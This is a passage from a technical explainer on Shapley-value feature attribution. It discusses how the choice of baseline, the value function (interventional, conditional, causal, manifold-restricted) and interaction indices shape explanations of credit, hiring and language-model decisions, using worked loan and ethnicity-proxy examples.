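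The features of a sparse autoencoder pose a different problem because most of them are inactive on most texts. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.1 in a linear score and is active in one text out of a hundred, always with a strength of 5, so that its average activity is 0.05. On a text that activates it, its share is 0.50 against a baseline of zero and 0.495 against the average. On a text that doesn't, its share is 0 against zero and −0.005 against the average. A thousand such inactive features would together contribute −5 against the average, ten times the size of the active feature's share.

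A baseline of zero keeps the list short, but it can never give credit to the absence of a feature. If a "steady job" feature is active for most accepted applicants and inactive for the one who was refused, the applicant may need to know that, and an average baseline would reveal it. However, the average is an odd point of comparison in a non-linear model, because this example's rare feature is never active at 0.05. Drawing baselines from real texts solves that problem but takes more computation.

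Merrick and Taly found a similar effect in a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains were zero for the person whose prediction they explained and for over 90% of people in the data. When they drew the reference cases from the data, capital gains got a share of −0.03. When they instead spread the reference cases evenly over all possible values, nearly every case had a capital gain. The share became −0.79, and the other four features got almost nothing.

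### How much the choice matters in practice

The clearest measurements come from credit scoring. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a procedure in which a lender applies Baseline Shapley to the gap between a refused applicant and an approved reference profile, then gives the applicant the factors with the largest shares as the main reasons for the refusal. Changing the reference profile can change the reasons the applicant receives.

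Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to test how often the choice of reference cases changes the leading reason for a decline. In each of five simulations, they compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 applicants who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the declined applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the references fixed, changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of reference mattered more than the model's errors.

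In Sudjianto and Burakov's most dramatic case, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The random references also used 53% on average, but only about half had paid late. With these references, the attributions were 1.87 for late payments and −0.07 for revolving credit, on a log-odds scale. The similar references had all paid late but used only 27% of their credit on average. With them, the attributions were 0.61 for late payments and 1.14 for revolving credit. The total gap was almost identical, at 1.76 and 1.75. They selected this case because the change was so large, so it isn't typical.

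Changing the reference cases does not always change the attributions much. *Do not explain without context* (2021) computes attributions for one credit applicant against three reference groups: all applicants, those who defaulted and those who repaid. Using the applicants who repaid gave similar attributions to using all applicants, because most applicants had repaid.

Even when analysts agree on the reference population, they usually work with a sample from it, and a different sample can change the ranking. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions of the same model five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 training cases. With an FT-Transformer, a type of neural network, on a large credit dataset with ten features, two runs on the same applicant gave different leading features 42.9% of the time. On two much smaller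 datasets, the figures for the same kind of model were 4.4% and 5.9%.

The shares behind these rankings often changed very little, but many were nearly equal, so a small shift could reorder the features. This instability is less alarming for someone who reads the shares as approximate quantities, but it is serious for an applicant who receives only a list of top reasons. For one applicant in a smaller credit dataset, the model predicted a 0.94 probability of bad credit, yet no feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs. The median applicant in that dataset, however, had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs.

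Larger samples of reference cases make the results more consistent between runs. On the large credit dataset, the top three features differed between runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 reference cases and in 19% with 1,600. A popular alternative is to summarise the training data with a small number of typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the results much more consistent between runs, but that they often differed consistently from results using the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons when using typical cases, and in 6% when using random samples. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the reference cases represent the intended population.

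Rankings for a whole dataset can be far more stable than those for single decisions. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of cement-like materials, averaged the absolute shares over its test cases and found almost the same ranking with 50, 100, 150 and 200 reference cases. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to know which features matter overall, but it gives little evidence about whether the explanation of one refusal would change with a new sample of reference cases.

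Averaging over references can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had an average share of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest share of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with single references, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. With 100 references, its estimated share was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Merrick and Taly recommend reporting such intervals and checking the spread of the single-reference shares before relying on the average. The intervals measure uncertainty from sampling, but they can't show whether the analyst sampled from the right population.

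### Choosing a reference on purpose

The dependence on references is not necessarily a defect. Merrick and Taly note from research in psychology that people usually explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. To explain why a student's work got a B+, they would compare it with work that got an A−, not with every submission. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes the same defence of three common reference distributions: "each is the right answer to a different question". On this view, the mistake is to leave the reference at a software default and then read the shares as if they didn't depend on it.

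Merrick and Taly show that choosing the reference group deliberately can reveal more of the reasons for a decision. They explained why a model that predicts default rejected a high-income borrower, using a threshold that accepted only 15% of applications. Most applicants would therefore have been rejected too. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00 in a comparison with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 in a comparison with accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, but the comparison with accepted applicants showed three further disadvantages, and it is the one a rejected borrower would want.

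US law may let lenders choose the reference cases. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official interpretations of Regulation B, a US rule on credit decisions, let a lender select its reasons for refusing an applicant by comparing that applicant either with people who only just passed or with everyone who applied. Two lenders with the same model could follow this guidance and give the same applicant different reasons.

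In other settings, the question being asked suggests a particular reference case. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) replaces a candidate's protected attributes with those of the group that receives favourable decisions more often. It rejects the population average as a baseline on the grounds that a decision that used no protected information could then appear biased. This argument fails if the audit runs the model itself, because changing an input that the model ignores has no effect, whatever the new value. A better reason to reject the average is that the auditor wants to know whether the model would have treated a member of the advantaged group differently, and an average of two groups does not describe a member of either.

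Financial text offers another case where a single baseline makes sense. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) study FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial statements from −1 to 1. It gives about 0.94 to a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter. Their baseline is a plain sentence about a financial statement, which they confirmed FinBERT rates as neutral, at about −0.04. Against this baseline, "strong" has an attribution of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02.

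Chen and Guo also prove that a word's share can't be negative if swapping the word in for its baseline value never lowers the score, whatever the other words are. This rules out some absurd explanations without forcing the shares to match what analysts expect, because the condition concerns how the model behaves. But the result holds for every baseline, so it can't show that a particular one is neutral. If the baseline is a sentence about "record" earnings, "strong" might well get a share near zero or below, and that share would also be correct.

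The defence works only if the reader learns which reference cases were used. Suppose an auditor sees a share of 0.005 for a loan applicant's neighbourhood. The report adds that none of the 50 reference applicants has heavy debt or late payments, and that 48 of them live in the same neighbourhood as the applicant. The auditor can then see why the share is so small and ask for a comparison with people who live elsewhere. With only the shares, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model barely uses the address or the reference applicants mostly live in the same neighbourhood, or whether someone had picked them to get that result.

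## Should the model be tested on combinations that never occur?

If the concepts are correlated, the interventional value function may combine an applicant and a reference case into a person who doesn't exist, even when every reference case is a real person. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data. One record supplies "never married" and the other supplies "husband", so the model has to predict the income of a husband who has never married. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third feature almost always makes it differ from that product, so nearly every mixture is an impossible input.

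Training doesn't prepare a model for combinations that never occur, so its outputs on them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. These outputs still count fully towards the shares. Suppose that everyone in the bank's records with late payments also has heavy debt. Two of the eight coalitions, late payments alone and late payments with the neighbourhood, then describe applicants who don't exist. The bank's model scores both at 0.20. A second model could score both at 0.60 and otherwise agree with the first. The two models would treat every real applicant identically, but the share for debt would fall from 0.433 in the first to 0.233 in the second, and the share for late payments would rise from 0.233 to 0.433.

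### Credit for a concept the model never reads

The conditional value function avoids this problem:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here X is a case drawn from the data, and the average covers only cases that match the applicant on every concept in S. When S contains only late payments, v is the average score of people with late payments, all of whom have heavy debt. The calculation never uses the scores of 0.20 and 0.60 for imaginary applicants, so both models get the same shares.

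The drawback is that a concept can get credit without having any effect on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model that computes y² and ignores its other input, x. Their data contain three kinds of case:

| How common | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely rare | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| about half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| about half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5, so for the case (5, 5) there is a difference of about 22.5 to explain. The two value functions disagree about what x contributes:

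| What is known | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x = 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| y = 5 | 25 | 25 |
| both | 25 | 25 |

Under the conditional function, x adds 22.5 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its share is 11.25, and so is y's. Under the interventional function, x gets 0 and y gets 22.5. x gets credit under the conditional function because the only case with x = 5 also has y = 5, so anyone who learns x can work out y.

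This seems to contradict the dummy axiom, which gives nothing to a concept that adds nothing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain that the axiom still holds for v, because x does change v. The axiom doesn't guarantee anything about the model f, which is what people care about.

Conditional shares also depend on which irrelevant concepts the analyst lists. Adding a third column that the model ignores but that also identifies the rare case would give each column 7.5 and reduce y's share by a third. Kumar and colleagues show this with a feature that duplicates another, and warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers.

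Sundararajan and Najmi found the same behaviour in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten measurements. The conditional values also gave credit to the seven it didn't use. When nobody else shares any of a patient's exact values, each value identifies the patient by itself and all ten measurements get equal shares. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches helps, but the shares then depend on what counts as similar.

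### Explaining the model or the data

The dispute over the two functions goes back to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional function, then approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to using the interventional one. Other researchers tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues objected that the interventional function was the right definition. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. If a clerk at the bank types a different address, the debt field stays the same. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged.

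Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. Interventional values came closer to this than conditional values did. But for a linear model, as for a linear probe, the interventional value is exactly this product, so the result was almost guaranteed, apart from sampling error.

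The best evidence against testing a model on combinations that never occur comes from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs that real cases occupy. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of cases, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector classified every case correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the largest shares. A quarter of the interventional explanations failed to do this when the data had the least noise, and two-thirds failed when it had the most. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

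The interventional calculation failed because it created outliers. Mixing a case near 0 with a case near 1 breaks the usual pattern in the same way that a real outlier does. The calculation may accurately describe how the detector responds to such mixtures, but that doesn't tell an analyst why the detector flagged this case. Unlike most auditors, Frye and colleagues had written the formula that generated the data, so they could sample directly from the correct conditional distributions.

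In another experiment, they trained a model to predict, from people's use of ten other drugs, whether they had taken LSD. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten drugs and calculated how much accuracy each drug added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original model. So if a model predicts well, its conditional values show which concepts carry information about the outcome. ConceptSHAP measures something similar, and conditional values have the same weakness as evidence of what the model uses.

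Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that each function suits a different purpose. In their loan example, they trained a linear model on records from an online lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by their shares under each function, then set the top features to their average values one at a time. Predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This test also favours the interventional function by design, but it reflects a real need, since a refused applicant gains nothing from changing a feature the model doesn't use.

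Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the others, and conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than interventional values did. This matters to a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who wants all the promising candidates, including those the model ignored. But the conditional calculation wasn't essential, because interventional values worked about as well with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

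### Did the model use ethnicity?

A bank may say its model does not use ethnicity even though applicants' addresses largely reveal it. As before, the model scores applicants with heavy debt and late payments 0.90 if they live in the neighbourhood and 0.60 if they don't. Suppose half of these applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 90% of the minority and 10% of the others live in the neighbourhood. The model's inputs include address but not ethnicity.

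A minority applicant from the neighbourhood scores 0.90, which is 0.15 above the average of 0.75. The interventional function attributes all of this difference to the neighbourhood and none to ethnicity. Under the conditional function, knowing only the applicant's ethnicity raises the expected score to 0.87, so ethnicity receives 0.06 of the difference and the neighbourhood receives 0.09.

The interventional value of zero for ethnicity supports the claim that the model's formula doesn't contain ethnicity, but not the claim that ethnicity makes no difference to how applicants fare, because minority applicants score 0.87 on average and the others 0.63. Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional values can help uncover proxies for ethnicity, as in redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people from certain districts.

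However, a positive conditional share doesn't show that the bank has done anything wrong. Ethnicity would also get a positive share if the model used only debt and minority applicants were more often in debt. Nor does a conditional share show which input the model uses. If everyone in the minority lived in the neighbourhood and nobody else did, ethnicity and address would each get 0.075, whether the model used ethnicity, address or both.

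An auditor who suspects a proxy can compare the two groups' average scores directly and then test which inputs produce the gap. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths among 25,535 people, but it still received credit under the conditional values because it was correlated with features such as waist size. They suggest using such credit to find proxies for excluded attributes, but concede that ordinary correlation analysis can find them too.

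### Adding causes to the calculation

Conditional values treat every correlation alike, even though changing one concept may or may not change another. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a function that takes the difference into account:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the concepts in S and lets the consequences follow in the real world. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation, but for them, setting one input never affects another. In the causal version, a concept can affect the model's output both directly and through other concepts.

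Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Interventional values are the same for a 13°C day in autumn and in winter. Causal values differ because 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, and they give the season half of its indirect effect through temperature.

Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye, Rowat and Feige, give all the credit to the season. They use the conditional function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This drops the symmetry axiom but keeps the others. The method doesn't require a full causal diagram, because an analyst can impose just the known orderings.

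The methods give different results in the ethnicity example. The table shows their results for the model that uses only the address and for another that uses only ethnicity, which scores minority applicants 0.90 and everyone else 0.60. The table is based on the assumption that ethnicity influences where people live.

| Method | Address-only model: ethnicity | Address-only model: neighbourhood | Ethnicity-only model: ethnicity | Ethnicity-only model: neighbourhood |
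|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Causal | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 |

Causal values give the neighbourhood no credit in the ethnicity-only model because moving house doesn't change anyone's ethnicity. This improves on conditional values, but causal values depend on the causal assumption. If ethnicity and address were correlated only because of a common cause, the causal share for ethnicity in the address-only model would be 0 instead of 0.06. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal diagrams that all fit the same data, so an auditor can't choose between them from the data alone. A bank and a regulator could accept the same model and records and still disagree about the share because they disagree about why ethnicity and address are correlated.

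The ordering can make a large difference. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a model on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. With ordinary conditional values, sex had a relatively small share. When age, sex, native country and race had to come before all other features, sex had the largest share, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. They also describe a fairness standard under which a sensitive attribute may influence the output only through approved "resolving" variables. A regulator might approve debt but not neighbourhood.

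Heskes and colleagues point out a weakness of the asymmetric version. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true. For an output of 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the shares become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the second. An auditor should therefore be able to defend every ordering the calculation imposes. Researchers continue to propose causal variants, such as *cc-Shapley* (2026), but they all still require knowledge of the causes.

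### Discarding the impossible mixtures

A compromise is to mix cases as the interventional function does, but throw away the unrealistic results. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call their version ManifoldShap:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr]$$

Z is the region of realistic inputs, and a classifier can estimate whether an input belongs to it. If late payments never occur without heavy debt, then for the coalition of late payments alone, the model is evaluated only on mixtures that include heavy debt.

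Taufiq and colleagues tested this on a model that uses only one of two strongly correlated features. Across 500 cases, they counted how often each method gave the unused feature the larger share of the attribution. The interventional function never did, ManifoldShap did in 4% of cases, and the conditional function did in over 30%. They then changed the model's output only in a region that contained about one real case in a thousand. After this change, the interventional function ranked the wrong feature first in more than half the cases, and ManifoldShap did in about 10%.

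ManifoldShap is much more robust here, but it no longer guarantees that an unused concept gets zero, because such a concept can still affect which mixtures are kept and so change the average. Widening Z brings the results closer to ordinary interventional values but admits stranger inputs. Narrowing it has the opposite effect. Taufiq and colleagues warn that accuracy falls most when realistic cases fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. This happens when concepts are tightly correlated, which is when an overseer most needs the compromise. An auditor who wants to certify that a model never uses an attribute should still use the unrestricted interventional function.

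### Estimating conditional values

Conditional values need an average for every coalition, but real datasets rarely contain enough exact matches. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares the main solutions. Some methods generate plausible values for the missing concepts. Others train a second model to predict the first model's output from the concepts that are present. For example, an analyst can estimate v for debt alone by training a model to predict the refusal score from debt. If the form of the data's distribution is known, using it generally gives the most accurate shares. Otherwise, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a generative method or a second model that resembles the first.

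Training a separate model for each coalition is slow. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a new table as context and predicts without further training. For a model that predicts the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from eight features, TabPFN did 3.3% better than the previous best method and cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes, although it ran on faster hardware.

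TabPFN gave the best results in three of five tests on real data, all with smooth models, whose output changes gradually with the input. It did worse on the other two models, which were built from decision trees. Olsen and Christensen call the loss slight, but for a model of wine quality TabPFN's error score was between 0.129 and 0.145, compared with 0.071 for the best method. Assuming that the features were independent also gave a score of 0.145. Since many credit models consist of decision trees, an auditor shouldn't assume that the fastest method is accurate enough.

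Computing conditional shares is still slow even with TabPFN. With 14 features there are 16,384 coalitions, and the more accurate settings took about three days to explain 162 predictions. A conditional share also depends on two models, the one being examined and the one that estimates the averages. If an attribute the model never uses gets a small share, an overseer can't tell from the share alone whether it reflects a real correlation or an estimation error.

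### Training the model for the test

All these methods explain the model without changing how it was trained. Madsen and colleagues instead train the model on the kinds of incomplete input that the explanation will use. In training Steerling-8B, they replaced randomly chosen words, from none to all of them, with a special mask and had the model restore them. The model learned to handle missing words, so removing a word to measure its effect gives it a familiar kind of input instead of a broken sentence.

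Training a model with masked inputs removes the main objection to testing it on incomplete ones, but it creates a new difficulty for Shapley values. Suppose a bank trains its model on applications with random blanks. When debt is blank, a good model will use the neighbourhood to guess it. The neighbourhood then changes v in coalitions without debt and receives a share of the credit, even if the model ignores it whenever an application is complete. Madsen and colleagues limit this problem by removing one word at a time from the full text. Training with masks also does little for an overseer who must judge a model already in use, because retraining would produce a different model and the explanation would describe that one.

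Deleting a concept inside a network can also create a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose the SAE features for "married" and "husband" are always active together. Setting "married" to zero while "husband" stays active gives the later layers a combination that no text produces, and their response may be as arbitrary as the response to an impossible applicant. Madsen and colleagues count an edit to a concept as valid only if it keeps the concept's activity within its observed range or uses sampled values.

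Such a limit rules out extreme values, but zero is a normal value for almost every SAE feature, and "never married" and "husband" are each common in census records. An analyst who checks concepts one at a time can't detect that two of them never occur together. To do that, the analyst would have to compare the whole edited state with states that real texts produce, much as ManifoldShap checks whole inputs.

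## What happens to the credit when concepts act together?

Even with a suitable reference and realistic inputs, some effects come from several concepts acting together. In the loan table, the neighbourhood raises the score only if the applicant also has heavy debt. The Shapley method has to assign the credit for such an effect to individual concepts, and it splits that credit equally among the concepts that produce the effect.

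### Splitting each joint effect equally

Game theorists measure joint effects with Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi. A coalition's dividend is the part of its score that its smaller coalitions don't account for. Debt alone raises the applicant's score by 0.20 and late payments alone raise it by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the pair has a dividend of 0.20. In general, the dividend of a coalition S is

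$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where the sum runs over S and all the smaller coalitions inside it. Il Idrissi and colleagues restate a classical result that a concept's Shapley value is the sum of m(S)/|S| over all the coalitions that contain it. The loan shares can therefore be rebuilt from the dividends:

| Coalition | Dividend | Part for D | Part for L | Part for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
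| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | | |
| L | 0.10 | | 0.10 | |
| P | 0 | | | 0 |
| D and L | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| D and P | 0.20 | 0.10 | | 0.10 |
| L and P | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| D, L and P | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.133 |

All of the neighbourhood's share comes from effects that also need debt. The axioms force an equal split of these effects. Linearity lets us treat each joint effect as a separate game in which the concepts are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal parts. Without symmetry, the neighbourhood could get anything from 0 to 0.30 and the total would still be 0.80. A bank might argue for 0, because the address makes no difference for people without heavy debt, while a regulator might argue for 0.30, because none of that amount would arise if the model ignored addresses. The equal split doesn't settle this dispute, and Il Idrissi and colleagues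 find it unclear how to interpret that split meaningfully when the players are a model's features.

The dividends also explain why removing the neighbourhood lowers the score by 0.30, which is more than its Shapley value of 0.133. Removing a concept eliminates every joint effect it takes part in, including the parts that the Shapley value credits to other concepts. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.65 or more. Removing any one of the three concepts lowers the applicant's score to 0.60 or less, which would reverse the refusal, even though debt's Shapley value is more than three times the neighbourhood's.

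### When either concept is enough

Removing concepts one at a time can also hide their influence. Suppose another bank's model scores applicants 0.90 if they have a past bankruptcy, an unpaid court judgment or both, and 0.10 otherwise. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the score at 0.90, so a reviewer who relied on single removals would conclude that neither mattered. The Shapley value gives each 0.40, because each adds 0.80 when included first and nothing when included second, and the Shapley value averages the two.

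This is an advantage of Shapley attributions, since redundant information is common. A CV may reveal an applicant's sex through both a first name and membership of a women's sports club, so deleting only the name might leave a biased model's score unchanged. But the advantage shrinks as the number of redundant signals grows. If ten concepts were each enough for the refusal, each would get only 0.08, and an overseer looking for large shares could overlook all ten.

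A share of 0.40 also doesn't reveal that either concept is enough. Three quite different models give the same shares:

| How the two concepts work | Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Dividend of the pair | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| They add up independently | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Either is enough | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.40 |

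Clearing the court judgment is enough to get the applicant a low score under the first model but has no effect under the third. The pair's dividend distinguishes the three models because it is positive when the concepts reinforce each other and negative when they are redundant.

### Measuring what the shares leave out

The most troubling case for an auditor is when separate and joint effects cancel out. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) imagine a university with two departments, where admission depends only on the applicant's gender and chosen department. The rule is f = g + d − 2gd, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The university admits anyone with a score above 0. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, but a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If both variables average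 0 and are independent, the woman's gender adds 1 to her score when it is counted first and −1 when it is counted second. The Shapley value averages the two, so her gender gets a credit of 0, and so does her department.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, construct a similar case with two correlated features. The first feature has a separate effect of 0.4, and its half of the joint effect is −0.4, so its share is 0. Analysts often rank features by averaging the absolute shares over many people, but this doesn't undo the cancellation within each person's share. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking absolute values of the separate and joint effects before adding them.

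Shapley residuals flag such cases. The neighbourhood adds 0 to the empty coalition, 0.20 to debt, 0 to late payments and 0.30 to the two together, whereas it would add the same amount to every coalition if it acted independently of the other concepts. The method looks for coalition scores that change by these four amounts when the neighbourhood is added and stay the same when any other concept is added. If a concept interacts with others, no such scores exist, so the method finds the closest fit by least squares. The full coalition's score in this fit equals the concept's Shapley value when the empty coalition's score is set to 0. The residual is the list of differences between the changes in the fitted scores and the required changes.

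Residuals can be compared by dividing the size of each by the size of the contributions that the method tried to fit. In the loan example, this ratio is 0.27 for debt, 0.36 for late payments and 0.51 for the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood's share of the credit, the smallest of the three, is therefore the least reliable guide to what its concept does alone. In the example with bankruptcy and a court judgment, the ratio is 0.5 for both concepts. It would also be 0.5 if both were needed, so the ratio indicates an interaction but not which kind.

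Residuals also work for groups of concepts. Kumar and colleagues compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. The features are again independent and average 0, and all three equal 1 in the case being explained. Each feature's share is 1 in both models, but raising x₂ by 1 raises the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 2. In the second model, x₂ and x₃ have non-zero residuals, but the residual for the pair is zero, which shows that they interact only with each other.

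These interpretations hold for the interventional value function. With a conditional one, correlated features can produce residuals even in a model that only adds its inputs, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a residual came from the model or the data. Calculating residuals also requires evaluating every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 variables. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that practitioners may find residuals hard to understand.

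### Giving interactions their own numbers

Reporting joint effects separately is more informative. Listing every dividend would do this, but n concepts have 2ⁿ − 1 dividends, one for each non-empty coalition. Interaction indices shorten the list by including only terms for groups up to a chosen size, such as pairs. They differ in how they handle the effects of larger groups.

The Shapley-Taylor index (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2020) keeps the dividends of all groups below the maximum size and divides the dividend of each larger group equally among the groups of maximum size inside it. *Faith-Shap* (2022) instead chooses the terms that together best predict the scores of all coalitions, with most weight on very small and very large ones. *Faith-Shap* proves that only one index chosen this way also satisfies versions of the linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms for interactions.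 A third proposal, n-Shapley values, starts from the ordinary shares and moves the joint effects out of them step by step as the maximum size increases.

With pairs as the maximum size, the indices give these results for the loan applicant:

| Term | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap and n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| L | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| P | 0 | −0.017 |
| D and L | 0.233 | 0.250 |
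| D and P | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| L and P | 0.033 | 0.050 |

Both columns add up to 0.80. They differ only in how they distribute the three-way dividend of 0.10. Shapley-Taylor divides it among the three pairs, so late payments and the neighbourhood get a joint effect of 0.033 even though they have none without debt. Faith-Shap gives the neighbourhood a slightly negative effect of its own, although the neighbourhood never lowers the applicant's score. An auditor shouldn't read much into small terms of this kind.

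However, predictions are much more accurate with Faith-Shap's pairs. The true score for late payments and the neighbourhood without debt is 0.20. Adding their ordinary shares, 0.233 and 0.133, to 0.10 gives a prediction of 0.467. With Faith-Shap's pairs, the prediction is 0.217, and no coalition's prediction is off by more than 0.017.

The indices all give ordinary Shapley values when the maximum size is one, as *Faith-Shap* and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) note for their respective indices. They all give the dividends when the maximum size is large enough to cover every group. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) credits Bordt and von Luxburg with establishing the equivalence between the indices. The choice of index therefore matters less than the choice of maximum size.

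Even when every group of concepts has its own term, two concepts whose term is zero can still interact. The dividend for late payments and the neighbourhood is 0, but when debt is present, the neighbourhood adds 0.20 for someone without late payments and 0.30 for someone with them. The extra 0.10 appears only in the three-way term. Kumar and colleagues make the same criticism of Shapley-Taylor terms below the maximum size, which describe how concepts combine when no others are present.

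Interaction terms also depend on the reference cases. In the earlier comparison with people from the same neighbourhood, the interaction between debt and neighbourhood is counted as part of the separate effect of debt.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), the exact formula for Faith-Shap requires the scores of all coalitions, followed by a calculation that grows even faster than the number of coalitions. The list of terms also grows as concepts are added. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

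### Finding interactions in long prompts

Recent methods avoid calculating every term by assuming that only a few are large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption, finding that most interactions in language models are close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the assumption to search for interactions among about a thousand words or sentences, while earlier methods could handle about twenty.

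SPEX replaces chosen sets of words with a placeholder and records how the model's output changes. Each change combines the effects of many interactions between words. SPEX chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. If only a few interactions are large, it can work out which ones would have produced the recorded outputs. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identifies "never" and "fails" as a pair, whereas methods that score single words give each of them credit for the positive tone.

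Kang and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output after hiding random sets of words. They measure this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. On the eight loan scores, the ordinary shares get an R² of 0.61. The best possible list of one number per concept gets 0.88, and Faith-Shap's pairs get 0.997. On long texts, SPEX predicted outputs up to 20% better than methods that score single words.

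This test is useful, but it mostly uses badly damaged prompts, because a random set hides about half of the words on average. A high R² shows that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on those prompts. It shows less about small changes to an ordinary prompt, which are what auditors usually care about.

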